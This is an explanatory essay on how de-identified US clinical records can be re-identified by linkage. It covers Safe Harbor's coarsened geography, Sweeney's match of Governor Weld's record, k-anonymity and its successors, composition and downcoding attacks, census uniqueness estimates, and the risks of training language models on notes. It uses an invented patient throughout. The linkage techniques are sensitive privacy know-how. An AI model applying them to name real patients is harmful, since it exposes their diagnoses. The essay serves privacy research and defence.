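# Linkage re-identification of clinical records with coarsened geography, and what it means for language models trained on them

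## De-identified records, coarsened geography and model training

Epidemiologists use clinical records to count diseases, and software developers use them to train language models. A hospital in the United States that wants to share records for such purposes without asking every patient will usually de-identify them first. It removes the details that directly identify a person and makes some of the others less precise. The hospital may keep a less precise location instead of deleting it, because much research needs some idea of where people live. Coarsened geography is a location recorded this way, such as a three-digit ZIP area, a county or a state in place of a five-digit ZIP code.

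A de-identified record is not necessarily anonymous. In a linkage attack, an outsider tries to identify the patient by matching the details left in the record against information about named people.

An invented patient will make the terms concrete. Ruth Calder drives a school bus in Greenfield, a town in western Massachusetts. An emergency note about her, from an equally invented hospital, might run:

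> Ruth Calder, record no. 4471902, born 14 March 1963, 22 Orchard Street, Greenfield, MA 01301, tel. 413-555-0142. Seen at Pocumtuck Valley Hospital on 9 February 2025. 61-year-old woman, school bus driver, broke her left wrist and collarbone when her bus slid off Route 2 on ice. Has sarcoidosis. Recent travel: Anchorage, AK. Follow-up 20 February, PVH Hand Clinic, Dr Amin.

The patient's name, street address, phone number and record number are direct identifiers because each can identify her on its own. Her birth date, sex and ZIP code are quasi-identifiers because many people share each one, but perhaps nobody else shares all three. *Best Practices in Evolving Privacy Frameworks for Patient Age Data* gives the rule of thumb that the re-identification risk a value adds is inversely proportional to the number of people who share it. The same applies to combinations of values. By this rule,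 her job and her sarcoidosis (an uncommon inflammatory disease) are also quasi-identifiers, although they look like ordinary clinical content.

Auxiliary data is information the attacker gets from outside the de-identified records, such as a voter list with birth dates, a local news story about a crash, or a parent's post wishing the driver well. In the best-known linkage, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used a voter list to find the hospital record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts.

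After de-identification the note might look like this:

> [NAME], record no. [ID], born 1963, [ADDRESS], MA 013, tel. [PHONE]. Seen at [HOSPITAL] in 2025. Woman of 61, school bus driver, broken left wrist and collarbone after her bus slid off [LOCATION] on ice. Has sarcoidosis. Recent travel: Anchorage, AK. Follow-up 2025, PVH Hand Clinic, Dr Amin.

The de-identified record still contains quite a lot of information about Ruth Calder. US law allows some of it, and some was left in through a very common kind of mistake.

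### What the US privacy rule asks for

The second version follows Safe Harbor, one of two de-identification methods in the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, in the online federal code (eCFR), sets out the rule. The holder of the records must remove 18 kinds of identifier for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The list includes phone numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers and full-face photographs, and ends with a catch-all for any other unique number, characteristic or code. The requirements for places, dates and ages are more detailed.

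The holder must remove every geographic unit smaller than a state, including city and county, with one exception. The first three digits of the ZIP code may stay if all the ZIP codes that begin with them have a combined population of more than 20,000. Otherwise the holder replaces them with 000. In its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists 17 three-digit areas that did not meet this threshold in the 2000 census and warns holders to use newer figures where they exist. Calder's area, 013, is not among the 17, so her three digits stay.

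A de-identified record may keep only the year of any date tied to the patient, whether a birthday or the date of a blood test. It may give ages up to 89, but ages of 90 and over must go into a single group, as must any year that would reveal such an age. In HHS's example, a patient born in 1910 and treated in 2010 is listed as born "on or before 1920".

Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS reads this narrowly, so having heard of published re-identification studies does not count. Knowing that a record describes its patient as a former president of the state university does count, as does knowing that the press covered an unusual multiple birth. If Calder's hospital knew that the local paper had named the driver in the bus crash, removing the listed identifiers would probably not be enough.

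The 20,000 threshold applies to the ZIP area alone, even though the state may stay in the record beside it. *Three-digit zip codes and data privacy* (Cook, 2019) gives the example of area 834, which has about 200,000 residents, nearly all of them in Idaho but about 500 in Wyoming. A record marked "WY, 834" therefore obeys the rule for each field but narrows the patient to those 500. *Beyond Safe Harbor* (2021), a University of Nebraska poster, reports recovering two five-digit ZIP codes inside 013, Calder's own area, from de-identified data elements. This undoes the coarsening, though it falls far short of naming a person.

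The Privacy Rule's other method is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge examines the data, concludes that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying anyone is "very small", and documents the analysis supporting that conclusion. HHS sets no numerical threshold for "very small" and no fixed list of fields to remove. An expert might allow a county or a full date if other details are vague enough, or might require coarser data than Safe Harbor does. Some experts put an expiry date on their conclusion because more auxiliary data becomes available to attackers over time.

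Researchers often encounter limited data sets in the same setting as de-identified data. A limited data set leaves out 16 kinds of direct identifier but keeps town, state, full ZIP code and exact dates, so Calder's entry would still contain Greenfield, 01301 and 14 March 1963. It remains protected health information in law. A hospital may release it only for research, public health or health care operations, and only to a recipient who signs a data use agreement that includes a promise not to identify or contact the patients. The contract therefore provides most of the protection. Data that has passed Safe Harbor or expert determination needs no contract, because the Privacy Rule no longer applies to it. A hospital may post that data online or train a model on it. It is less settled whether the resulting model could itself count as health data.

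### Where places survive in the text, and how scrubbing misses them

Coarsening is easy in a structured header, where a program can cut 01301 to 013 and delete the town. It is harder in the narrative below, because people mention places there for many reasons. Safe Harbor covers free text as well as fields, but only where an identifier is recognisable as one. HHS discusses an intake note that contains only the stand-alone words "Newark, NJ". The phrase may stay because nobody can tell whether it refers to the patient's home, a previous clinic or the site of a car accident. Anchorage stays in Calder's note for much the same reason. Her occupation also hints at where she lives, since bus drivers usually live near their routes, but occupation is not among the 18 identifiers Safe Harbor lists.

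Whether hospital names must be removed is disputed. They are not on the list, and HHS sees no explicit requirement to remove the names of care providers. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, take the stricter view that the catch-all covers hospital abbreviations, building names and internal clinic codes. They argue that a specialist facility, a rare diagnosis and a date of service can together identify a patient even after every ordinary identifier has been removed. For coarsened geography the stricter view seems more sensible, whatever the legal position, because anyone who works out what "PVH" stands for has a better idea of where Calder lives than "013" provides.

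Hospitals scrub notes with software, since nobody can read millions of them by hand. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) traces the methods from dictionaries and hand-written patterns, through taggers trained on notes in which people have marked the identifiers, to general language models prompted with a description of what to remove. The software then replaces each identifier with a placeholder, as in Calder's second note, or with a realistic substitute. *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,381 scrubbed Stanford notes, uses substitutes. It gives patients and doctors new names, swaps locations for random credible ones, and shifts all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 90, which would preserve the eleven days between Calder's accident and her follow-up. Substitutes also make a real town that the software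 missed hard to pick out, because it appears among invented ones.

De-identification software misses some town names. Posada and colleagues measured the recall of four large language models, meaning the share of true identifiers each one found. None found more than 66% of the location mentions, although all four did well on dates and phone numbers. The large models did better on hospital names, which SHIELD counts separately. A smaller tagger built to run inside a hospital was less reliable. It found 79% of hospital names in the Stanford notes but only 39% in an older public collection from elsewhere, because it had largely learned the local names.

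To find out why this happens, Palacios and colleagues ran eight language models and several older tools on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital, in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Stanford's purpose-built scrubber TiDE removed 65% of the geographic identifiers, though it ran without its usual list of each patient's known details. The best language models removed between 69% and 99%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest overall, missed 211 identifiers of all kinds, or about two per note. Of these, 61 were local terms, mostly abbreviations such as "TCH" and the names of buildings. Adding those categories to the prompt reduced the 61 misses to 13, so the model could evidently recognise such names when instructed to look for them.

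The more troubling result is that the human annotators had missed identifiers. The models had also removed hundreds of items that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted these as errors. An expert checked 49 of these items in the ten notes with the largest disagreement and judged all of them to be identifiers. Marking the same terms wherever they occurred added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531, and 209 of the additions were geographic. Those ten notes were the worst cases, so the proportion will not hold for the whole collection. Still, the annotators had trained specifically to spot local identifiers, and published recall figures depend on this kind of annotation. True recall for places is probably somewhat lower than published.

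Deleting every doubtful word is a poor solution because scrubbers already delete too much. In 204 referral letters from Alberta, Aghakasiri and colleagues found that about five in six of the words that Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio removed were not identifiers. Some words lost this way are drug names or diagnoses, and removing them makes the note wrong as well as vague.

### How a language model learns from notes

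A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns a stretch of text into a probability for each word or word-piece that might come next. To train it, a program takes real text, hides the next word, compares the model's prediction with the true word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true word more likely. It does this billions of times. If a record reads "broken left wrist and collarbone after her bus", for example, training makes "bus" slightly more likely to follow the words before it. The program adjusts the parameters in the same way whether the text contains a fact about medicine or a fact about Ruth Calder, which is why people worry about memorisation, the retention of particular training text or of facts about particular people.

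Pretraining is this process run from scratch on a huge body of text. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, pretrained a model named NYUTron on 7.25 million notes about 387,144 patients of NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. NYUTron learned through a variant of the process, filling in words blanked out at random within a note. The team then fine-tuned it, which means training it further, usually for less time, on examples labelled with the right answer. One set of examples paired discharge notes with whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days.

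Its successor Lang1 is far larger. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, pretrained it on 180 million notes from 11.7 million NYU Langone patients, mixed with ordinary web text. They stripped the formatting from the notes and otherwise included the text "as-is". Privacy here depends on the data staying within the hospital's own systems.

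Before training GatorTronGPT, the University of Florida ran a de-identification system over 82 billion words of notes from about 2 million patients to remove HIPAA's 18 categories of identifiers. *A Study of Generative Large Language Model for Medical Research and Healthcare* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) includes a sample note generated by the model, in which a woman with a lung nodule attends a clinic whose name is a LOCATION tag. The model had learned to reproduce the placeholders that replaced real names. Any names the system missed remained in the training text, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic system removes every identifier.

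Few hospitals can afford to train a model from scratch, so many will take a pretrained general model and keep training it on their own notes, which is called continued pretraining. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) describes a run in which the open model Qwen3.5-9B made three passes over a billion tokens (word-pieces) of clinical notes. Its average prediction error on those notes fell from 0.19 in the first pass to 0.11 in the third, while its error on notes from 566 patients kept out of training rose from 0.41 to 0.45. A widening gap like this usually means that a model is learning particulars of its training text more than general patterns. How much of that text an outsider could extract has to be measured separately.

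### Three situations an attacker may be in

Re-identification "by AI" is at least three separate problems, though people discuss it as one. Evidence about one of them is often little help in assessing the others.

In the classical case, an attacker has the de-identified records themselves, in a shared or leaked file. The attacker can look at Calder's entry, count the other women born in 1963 who appear under 013, and take as long as needed to compare each of them with a voter list or a news story.

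Alternatively, an attacker who holds the records can use a language model to read them, even if the model was never trained on them. The model can apply general knowledge to many notes, for example to guess what PVH stands for, or to narrow down the month and district from a mention of an icy road and a school bus. Deleting the model would not remove the risk, because the identifying details are in the notes.

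In the remaining situation, the attacker cannot see the records and can reach only a model trained on them. How much access the attacker has depends on how the model was released. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that stay inside a hospital from those that the public can reach through a web page, through a programming interface or by downloading the parameters. The attacker could learn about Calder only from the model's behaviour, and a fluent note about a bus driver with a broken wrist might be her record or fiction.

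Tonekaboni and colleagues grade such leaks by what the attacker must already know and what the model then reveals. A neighbour who already knows about the crash and gets "sarcoidosis" out of the model has learned something new about a named woman. A stranger who asks for a typical emergency note and receives Calder's scrubbed one has a record without a name and must still do all of the linkage. The researchers add that attackers can often get the same information more easily from ordinary data breaches than from any model.

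## How a linkage attack works and what k-anonymity prevents

A linkage attack needs a table of records without names, a table of names, and some columns that appear in both. In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, held a file on about 135,000 employees and relatives, with nearly a hundred details about each medical encounter. The commission believed the data were anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, paid twenty dollars for the voter list for Cambridge, where Governor Weld lived. The list named 54,805 people.

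### Matching the governor's record

The attacker first chooses which columns to match on. In the example in *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002), the insurance file and the voter list both gave ZIP code, birth date and sex. The insurance file also held diagnoses, procedures, medications and charges, while the voter list held the names, addresses and party membership that the commission had left out.

Whether three columns are enough depends on how finely they divide people up. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, worked this out for Cambridge. Two sexes, five ZIP codes and the days of a hundred years make 365,000 possible combinations, or nearly seven for every voter on the list, so many voters would have a combination to themselves. (She put the share of all Americans who are probably unique on these details at 87%; a later estimate was 63%.)

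The attacker then joins the tables by listing and counting, for each insurance record, the voters with the same ZIP code, birth date and sex. Six people on the Cambridge voter list had Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and only one of the three lived in his ZIP code. Only one insurance record can have those details too, or the attacker would have to guess which was his. Sweeney's *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* reports that only one did.

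Finally, a careful attacker confirms the match with a fact not used in the join. When Weld collapsed on stage in May 1996 while receiving an honorary degree, newspapers reported which hospital admitted him, what tests he had, and that he went home the next day with a diagnosis of influenza. A record with that hospital, those dates and that diagnosis would almost certainly be his.

### How certain the match was

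The epidemiologist Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, argues that the news coverage identified Weld and that the voter list was unnecessary. The list covered only 55% of Cambridge's roughly 99,000 residents. A man who wasn't on it could have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code, in which case the match would not be unique in the population and the insurance record could have been his. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in Weld's ZIP code. Barth-Jones calculates a 38% chance that at least one of the others had Weld's birthday, and so a 62% chance that the voter match was right, or 66% using a lower count of the men.

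The objection is sound, but the 62% is probably too low. The calculation assumes that any of the 174 men might have shared Weld's birthday, although the voter list showed that none of the registered ones did. Barth-Jones himself estimated that about 35% of the city's adults were missing from the list. If that held for men of 50, only about 61 of the 174 were unlisted, and the chance that any of them shared Weld's birthday was about 15%.

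Another man in the ZIP code with Weld's birth date also matters only if the insurance record might belong to that man. Weld was a state employee, and Barth-Jones accepts that one could expect to find him in the insurance file. If Weld was in the file with his details entered correctly, and only one record had those details, that record was his, even if other men in the ZIP code shared his birth date. An attacker who knows that the target is in the file therefore does not need a complete list of the population.

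Most attackers would not know this about most people, and in those cases Barth-Jones's objection applies fully. He estimates that about 45,000 of Cambridge's 88,000 adults were unique on birth date, sex and ZIP code. About 29,000 of them, or 29% of all residents, were on the voter list and so could be exposed to the attack, but only if they also appeared in the insurance file. If even one unlisted person shares a voter's details, a match to that voter has at most a 50% chance of being correct. An attacker can therefore correctly name fewer people from a list than appear unique in it.

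Sweeney replied that she had not needed to know anything about Weld's medical misadventures, as Andrew Oram reports from a conversation with her in *Assessing the real risks of re-identifying patient data* (2012). She also argued, in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, that the case demonstrated a general method, in which any unique combination that appears in both a de-identified file and a named one can link them. Birth date, sex and ZIP code were only the columns she happened to use first, and she later used newspaper stories as the named source. In her view, the tests that found little risk in HIPAA-compliant data mostly tried the link the rule was designed to block. Deven McGraw, then a privacy official at HHS, replied in the same article that people keep citing attacks on data "anonymized" to no particular standard, and that there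 are few known cases involving data that met HIPAA's standard.

The general method seems to me­an more than the governor does.

Re-identifying one famous patient doesn't establish a success rate, and Khaled El Emam, a de-identification specialist, complained to Oram that nobody had ever fully documented the attack. But Barth-Jones's argument about voter lists doesn't show that the other columns of a medical file are safe. In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues later combined demographic and other fields to correctly re-identify about 25% of the records in a subset of an environmental health dataset that complied with Safe Harbor.

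### The definition of k-anonymity

A hospital cannot find out which lists an attacker holds or who is missing from them. Sweeney, who developed the idea with Pierangela Samarati, therefore put the condition on the released table itself. Let *T* be the table and *Q* the set of columns that the hospital counts as quasi-identifiers. Write *r*[*Q*] for the values that a row *r* has in those columns. Then *T* is k-anonymous with respect to *Q* if, for every row *r*,

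> the number of rows *s* in *T* with *s*[*Q*] = *r*[*Q*] is at least *k*.

The count includes *r* itself, so *k* must be at least 2 to give any protection. Rows with the same values in *Q* form a group. An attacker who knows only a patient's quasi-identifiers can find the right group but cannot identify the patient's row with confidence above 1/*k* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007, *t-Closeness*). This holds even if the attacker has a perfect register of the population and knows that the patient is in the table.

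The example uses nine invented women from western Massachusetts, and Ruth Calder is patient 1. The quasi-identifiers are ZIP code and birth date, and the hospital publishes the diagnosis unchanged because researchers need it.

| Patient | ZIP | Born | Published ZIP | Published birth | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01301 | 14 Mar 1963 | 013 | 1960s | Sarcoidosis |
| 2 | 01301 | 2 Nov 1963 | 013 | 1960s | Asthma |
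| 3 | 01376 | 30 Jun 1968 | 013 | 1960s | Diabetes |
| 4 | 01301 | 9 Jan 1972 | 013 | 1970s | Breast cancer |
| 5 | 01370 | 21 Aug 1975 | 013 | 1970s | Breast cancer |
| 6 | 01331 | 5 May 1975 | 013 | 1970s | Breast cancer |
| 7 | 01060 | 17 Feb 1961 | 010 | 1960s | Asthma |
| 8 | 01002 | 8 Oct 1964 | 010 | 1960s | Hepatitis C |
| 9 | 01027 | 26 Jul 1964 | 010 | 1960s | Depression |

With full ZIP codes and birth dates, every row is unique and *k* is 1. Cutting the birth dates to years pairs Calder with patient 2 but leaves the other seven women unique. Cutting the ZIP codes to three digits as well brings the table to the level of detail that Safe Harbor allows. There are now three pairs, but patients 3, 4 and 7 are still unique, so *k* is still 1 and a file can follow Safe Harbor while containing unique rows. The rows fall into three groups of three, raising *k* to 3, only when the hospital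 also widens the birth years to decades.

Someone who looks up Calder's birth date and ZIP code in a voter list now finds three records that could be hers, and has a one-in-three chance of picking the right one. But k-anonymity only limits how well an attacker can tell records apart, and the attacker may still learn something about Calder without knowing which record is hers.

### Learning a diagnosis without finding the row

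Suppose a neighbour knows that patient 4 is in the table. The neighbour cannot tell which of the three rows for 013 and the 1970s is the patient's, but still learns that she has breast cancer, because all three women do. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, call this a homogeneity attack. They estimate that in a table of 60,000 people with three equally common diagnoses, divided into groups of five, about one group in 81 would share a single diagnosis by chance alone. That is about 148 groups, or 740 people. Real diagnoses cluster by age and place, so the number in a real table could well be higher.

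Outside knowledge can have the same effect in a mixed group. Calder's sister knows that Calder has neither asthma nor diabetes, so she can infer from the table that Calder has sarcoidosis. General knowledge about a population can also be enough. Machanavajjhala and colleagues imagine an attacker who has narrowed a young Japanese woman's condition to heart disease or a viral infection, and who concludes that it is the infection because heart disease is rare among Japanese people.

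Their remedy, ℓ-diversity, requires every group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive column. The simplest version counts distinct values. The breast cancer group has only one, so the hospital might merge it with Calder's group and publish "013, 1960–79" for all six women. The merged group has four distinct diagnoses, but half its members have breast cancer, so a neighbour who guessed breast cancer would still be right half the time. A stricter version uses entropy, which is higher when the values are more evenly spread. If *p* is the share of a group with a given diagnosis, the sum of −*p* log *p* over the diagnoses must be at least log ℓ. For the merged group the sum is log 3.46, so the group passes for ℓ = 3 and fails for ℓ = 4.

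Li and colleagues point out that a diverse group can still reveal a lot about its members. In their example, 1% of 10,000 people test positive for a virus. A group in which half the members are positive is as diverse as a two-valued column allows, but anyone known to be in it has a 50% chance of infection instead of 1%. Distinct diagnoses can also be similar. If the three diagnoses in a group are gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer, an employer who knows that someone is in the group learns that they have a stomach condition.

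Their own condition, t-closeness, requires the distribution of the sensitive column within each group to be within a distance *t* of its distribution in the whole table. They use the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, which can treat gastritis as closer to an ulcer than to flu. If all diagnoses count as equally far apart, this is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares in the group and in the table. In the nine-row table, breast cancer makes up a third of all rows and all of the 1970s group, so that group's distance is 0.67. Merging reduces it to 0.28. The table as a whole improves only to 0.56, because the 010 group is still that far from the overall distribution.

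t-closeness limits how much the groups in a table may differ. This is a serious drawback for medical research, because an epidemiologist may want the table in order to see whether a disease is more common in one area or age group. Li and colleagues acknowledge the loss but argue that an observer who sees the relationship between disease and area or age too clearly learns too much about individuals.

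### Intersecting two releases

Now suppose Calder has also been treated at another hospital, which publishes its own 3-anonymous table. Its group for 013 and the 1960s has three rows, with diagnoses of sarcoidosis, migraine and high blood pressure. Anyone who knows that she attended both hospitals can compare the diagnoses in the two groups and see that only sarcoidosis appears in both. The two tables together therefore disclose her disease, even though each one is 3-anonymous.

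Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, measured how often this happens. They drew two samples with 5,000 people in common from each of two census datasets and anonymised the samples separately, with occupation standing in for the diagnosis. At *k* = 5, comparing the samples revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in the first dataset and about 60% in the second. It narrowed the occupation to four possibilities or fewer for more than 60% in the first and about 95% in the second. The experiment assumed that the attacker knew who was in both samples and could find each person's group.

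Larger values of *k* reduced the damage, as did ℓ-diversity and t-closeness. But data protected by either of those two methods still leaked considerable information and was much vaguer. In the larger dataset, with *k* = 10, the average group had 45 people under k-anonymity alone, close to 450 with ℓ = 5, and nearly 1,300 with *t* = 0.4.

These figures come from census data, and a hospital's would differ. The worse-affected dataset had 247 possible occupations, and the other had only 14. There are many hundreds of diagnosis codes, so hospital data may be closer to the worse-affected dataset. However, Ganta and colleagues found that how evenly people are spread over the values matters more than the number of values.

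### Undoing the generalisation

An attacker can sometimes use the published table alone to recover part of what the hospital has hidden. This weakness arises because anonymising software usually generalises values in fixed steps, such as shortening the ZIP code 01301 to 0130 and then to 013, and a good program stops as soon as the table reaches the required *k*, since every further step makes the data less useful. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, calls a method hierarchical if it uses such fixed steps and minimal if it never generalises more than the chosen *k* requires.

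How far the software generalized the data can help a reader infer the hidden values. If the three women in Calder's group had all been born in 1963, a program that generalizes no more than necessary would have published 1963. It published "1960s", so they were not all born that year. This reveals little, but more can be inferred when *k* is low and a column has few possible values. In Cohen's smallest example, *k* is 2 and the columns record whether a person is old and whether the person is rich. Two rows match, and the program has hidden whether each person is old. If both people had been old, or neither had, the program could have published that value and kept the rows identical, so exactly one of them is old.

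Cohen calls the recovery of hidden detail downcoding, and proves that for every *k* there are kinds of data, with matching generalisation ladders, for which every minimal hierarchical method is vulnerable to it. In one construction, the records fall into clusters, with some records close to the centre of their cluster and others widely scattered. An attacker who knows this general pattern can almost always narrow the values in at least three-eighths of the columns for a fixed fraction of the records. A more contrived construction exposes every column of every record. Both constructions need tables with many columns, but the attacker needs no auxiliary data about the people in the table, and the attacks work even if the holder treats every column as a quasi-identifier. In that case ℓ-diversity and t-closeness are equivalent to k-anonymity, so they do not help.

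The proof refutes the common belief that k-anonymity always protects people as long as the holder lists enough quasi-identifiers. Whether a generalised value stays hidden also depends on the data, and *k* alone does not indicate when the data make that value recoverable. The proof does not show that downcoding is a practical threat to any particular hospital file. Cohen did not try the attack on real anonymising software and knew of no free package that guarantees minimal output. Downcoding also yields more detailed records without names, so an attacker would still have to link them to people.

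### The assumptions behind k

*k*-anonymity is meant to protect people, but its definition counts rows. Sweeney assumes that each row describes a different person, whereas hospital files often have a row for each visit. If Calder had come in three times, her three visits could form a group that satisfies *k* = 3 and contains nobody else.

*k*-anonymity can also fail if rows change after the groups are counted. Harvard and MIT published data about 476,532 students on their online platform EdX, with *k* set at 5 to comply with the federal law on student records. One of their requirements was that at least five students share every combination of courses taken, but Cohen found 245 students with a combination that no one else shared. Cohen suspects that the team met this requirement first and then deleted rows to meet the others, which left some groups too small.

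The holder must know in advance which columns an attacker could match. Sweeney assumes this but concedes that a holder cannot always know what each recipient knows. The EdX team drew up 17 lists of quasi-identifiers. One covered the courses a student had taken, and each of the others covered a student's sex, birth year, country, and enrolment and forum posts in a single course. The team protected each list but not their combination, and 33,925 students (7.1%) were unique on that combination. Many students had left personal details blank, so some of them may not really be unique, but 9,125 remained unique even if every blank could match any value.

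Cohen then paid $119.95 for a month's access to LinkedIn's recruiting search and looked for 135 students whose course certificates made them stand out. Three matched, with an estimated confidence of 90–95%, but the ethics board did not allow Cohen to contact them to check. All three had dropped or failed a course that did not appear on their profile.

This assumption is even harder to meet for clinical notes, because a narrative has no fixed columns to list. Calder's note mentions her bus crash, which the local paper may also have reported. If the hospital counts the crash as a quasi-identifier, it must either find two more women with the same accident or make the description of the accident vaguer. If it does not, anyone who has read about her crash in the paper could pick her out of her group of three.

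K-anonymity applies to one release at a time. Sweeney gives an example in which one holder publishes two versions of the same file, each 2-anonymous. The first blurs some patients' race and ZIP code, and the second blurs birth year and sex, but both leave the medical problem unchanged. Matching the versions on that column combines the unblurred values from each, and a white man born in 1964 in ZIP code 02138 is again unique. The same problem arises when a hospital updates its file with new patients. Sweeney's solution is to build each new version from the last published one, or to treat every column already published as a quasi-identifier. A hospital can do this with its own files, but it cannot control what another hospital publishes about the same patients.

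## How far coarser geography reduces unique matches

k-anonymity counts the rows in a file. An attacker who wants to put a name to a row also needs to know how many people outside the file share its details. If Ruth Calder is the only woman in her ZIP code born on 14 March 1963, a complete register of residents leads straight to her. Population uniqueness is the share of people in that position, and researchers estimate it from the census because no hospital file covers everybody.

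### Estimates from the 1990 and 2000 censuses

Sweeney's figure of 87% comes from 1990 census counts for 29,343 ZIP codes. The counts gave the number of residents in each of eight age bands but not their birthdays, so Sweeney compared the number of residents in each band with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. The band from 19 to 24, for example, has 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a ZIP code had 4,380 or fewer residents in that band, she counted all of them as likely to be unique. If it had more, she counted none. She repeated this for towns and counties, and for less exact birth dates.

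*Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) used better data from the 2000 census, which counted the men and women at each year of age in 33,233 ZIP areas and 3,219 counties. Golle assumed that births are spread evenly across the year and calculated how many people would share their birthday with no one else of the same sex and age in their area.

| Place (combined with sex) | Full birth date | Birth month and year | Birth year |
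|---|---|---|---|
| Five-digit ZIP, Sweeney | 87.1% | 3.7% | 0.04% |
| Town, Sweeney | 58.4% | 3.6% | 0.04% |
| County, Sweeney | 18.1% | 0.04% | 0.00004% |
| Five-digit ZIP, Golle | 63.3% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| County, Golle | 14.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

(Sweeney's abstract has 53% for towns, which is the figure people usually quote, but her results section has 58.4%.)

Sweeney and Golle roughly agree about counties but differ widely on ZIP codes. Golle also calculated the 1990 ZIP code figure and got 61%, so population change does not explain the difference. Golle had no definite explanation but suspected the 1990 data, because the full count was not available by ZIP code and the smaller sample that was available gave less precise ages. Sweeney's counting rule probably matters more, and a short calculation shows why.

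### A formula for the unique share

Suppose *N* people live in an area, and each has one of *m* equally likely combinations of sex and birth date. Pick one resident. Any other resident has a different combination with probability 1 − 1/*m*, so the chance that all *N* − 1 others do is

> (1 − 1/*m*)^(*N* − 1) ≈ e^(−*N*/*m*).

The approximation is good when *m* is large. Every resident has the same chance of being unique, so that chance is also the expected share of residents who are unique. In *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate*, Cook assumes that ages are spread evenly up to 78, so that *m* = 2 × 365 × 78 = 56,940, and that an average ZIP area has 9,330 residents. The formula then gives 84.8% unique. Ten simulations with random birth dates gave between 84.3% and 85.7%.

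One of Cook's readers noticed that Sweeney had used a hard threshold where she needed a probability. In a ZIP code with exactly 4,380 residents aged 19 to 24, her rule counts all of them as unique. But *N* equals *m* there, so the formula gives e^(−1), or about 37%. With one more resident, the rule counts nobody as unique, although the expected share is still about 37%. Sweeney bases the rule on the pigeonhole principle, which guarantees that some people share a combination when people outnumber combinations, but not that everyone is unique otherwise.

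Most age bands in ZIP codes are below their thresholds, so the rule overstates uniqueness there. Many age bands in counties are above their thresholds, so the rule fails to count the unique people in them. The two errors partly cancel in the national county figure, which would explain why that figure is close to Golle's. For ZIP codes, 63% is the better estimate.

Later national figures are scarce. Barth-Jones (2019), in *Informing the Public*, lists 28% alongside the 87% and the 63%, but the 28% is the share of volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who publish their genetic data, that Sweeney and colleagues could name from ZIP code, sex and birth date. That share depends on which lists of names the researchers had, as well as on how many volunteers were unique. Barth-Jones has also charted uniqueness state by state from the 2010 census. HHS still relies on Sweeney and Golle, and says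 only that "over 50%" of residents are unique.

### Coarser dates do more than coarser places

The formula depends only on the ratio of *N* to *m*, which increases when coarser geography raises *N* or a coarser birth date lowers *m*. Cutting a birth date to its year divides *m* by 365, leaving 2 × 78 = 156 combinations. Cutting the ZIP code to three digits has a smaller effect that varies widely by area. Cook puts the average three-digit area at about 350,000 people. Going from an average five-digit area to a three-digit area of 370,000 people multiplies *N* by about 40, but going to one just above Safe Harbor's 20,000 threshold only doubles it.

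Calder's area, 013, had 83,411 residents according to *Massachusetts ZIP Code Information* (2003), a state list drawn up for HIPAA purposes. With the same even spread as before, the numbers come out like this:

| Area | Residents | Unique on sex and full birth date | Average group on sex and birth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average five-digit ZIP area | 9,330 | 85% | 60 |
| Smallest permitted three-digit area | 20,000 | 70% | 128 |
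| Calder's area, 013 | 83,411 | 23% | 535 |
| Three-digit area of 370,000 | 370,000 | 0.15% | 2,372 |

In the smallest permitted areas, coarsening the birth date provides most of the protection. If a hospital published full birth dates there, seven residents in ten would be unique even with a three-digit ZIP code. Coarsening the date also has the larger effect in Golle's census figures. Replacing the ZIP code with the county but keeping the full date lowers the unique share from 63.3% to 14.8%. Keeping the five-digit ZIP code but cutting the date to the year lowers it to 0.2%.

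Krzyzanowski and Manson (2022), in *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor*, recount that HHS proposed in 1999 to allow no place smaller than a state, but allowed most three-digit ZIP code areas after public comments. This change gave little help to anyone trying to re-identify patients with only a voter list, because the rule still withheld the day and month of birth. An expert who wants to restore exact birth dates for research can't rely on three-digit ZIP codes for the same protection.

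As Sweeney points out, a patient's age and the calendar year of the visit leave two possible birth years, so the group of people who match is roughly twice as large as it would be with an exact birth year. Calder's scrubbed note also gives her birth year, which removes this protection.

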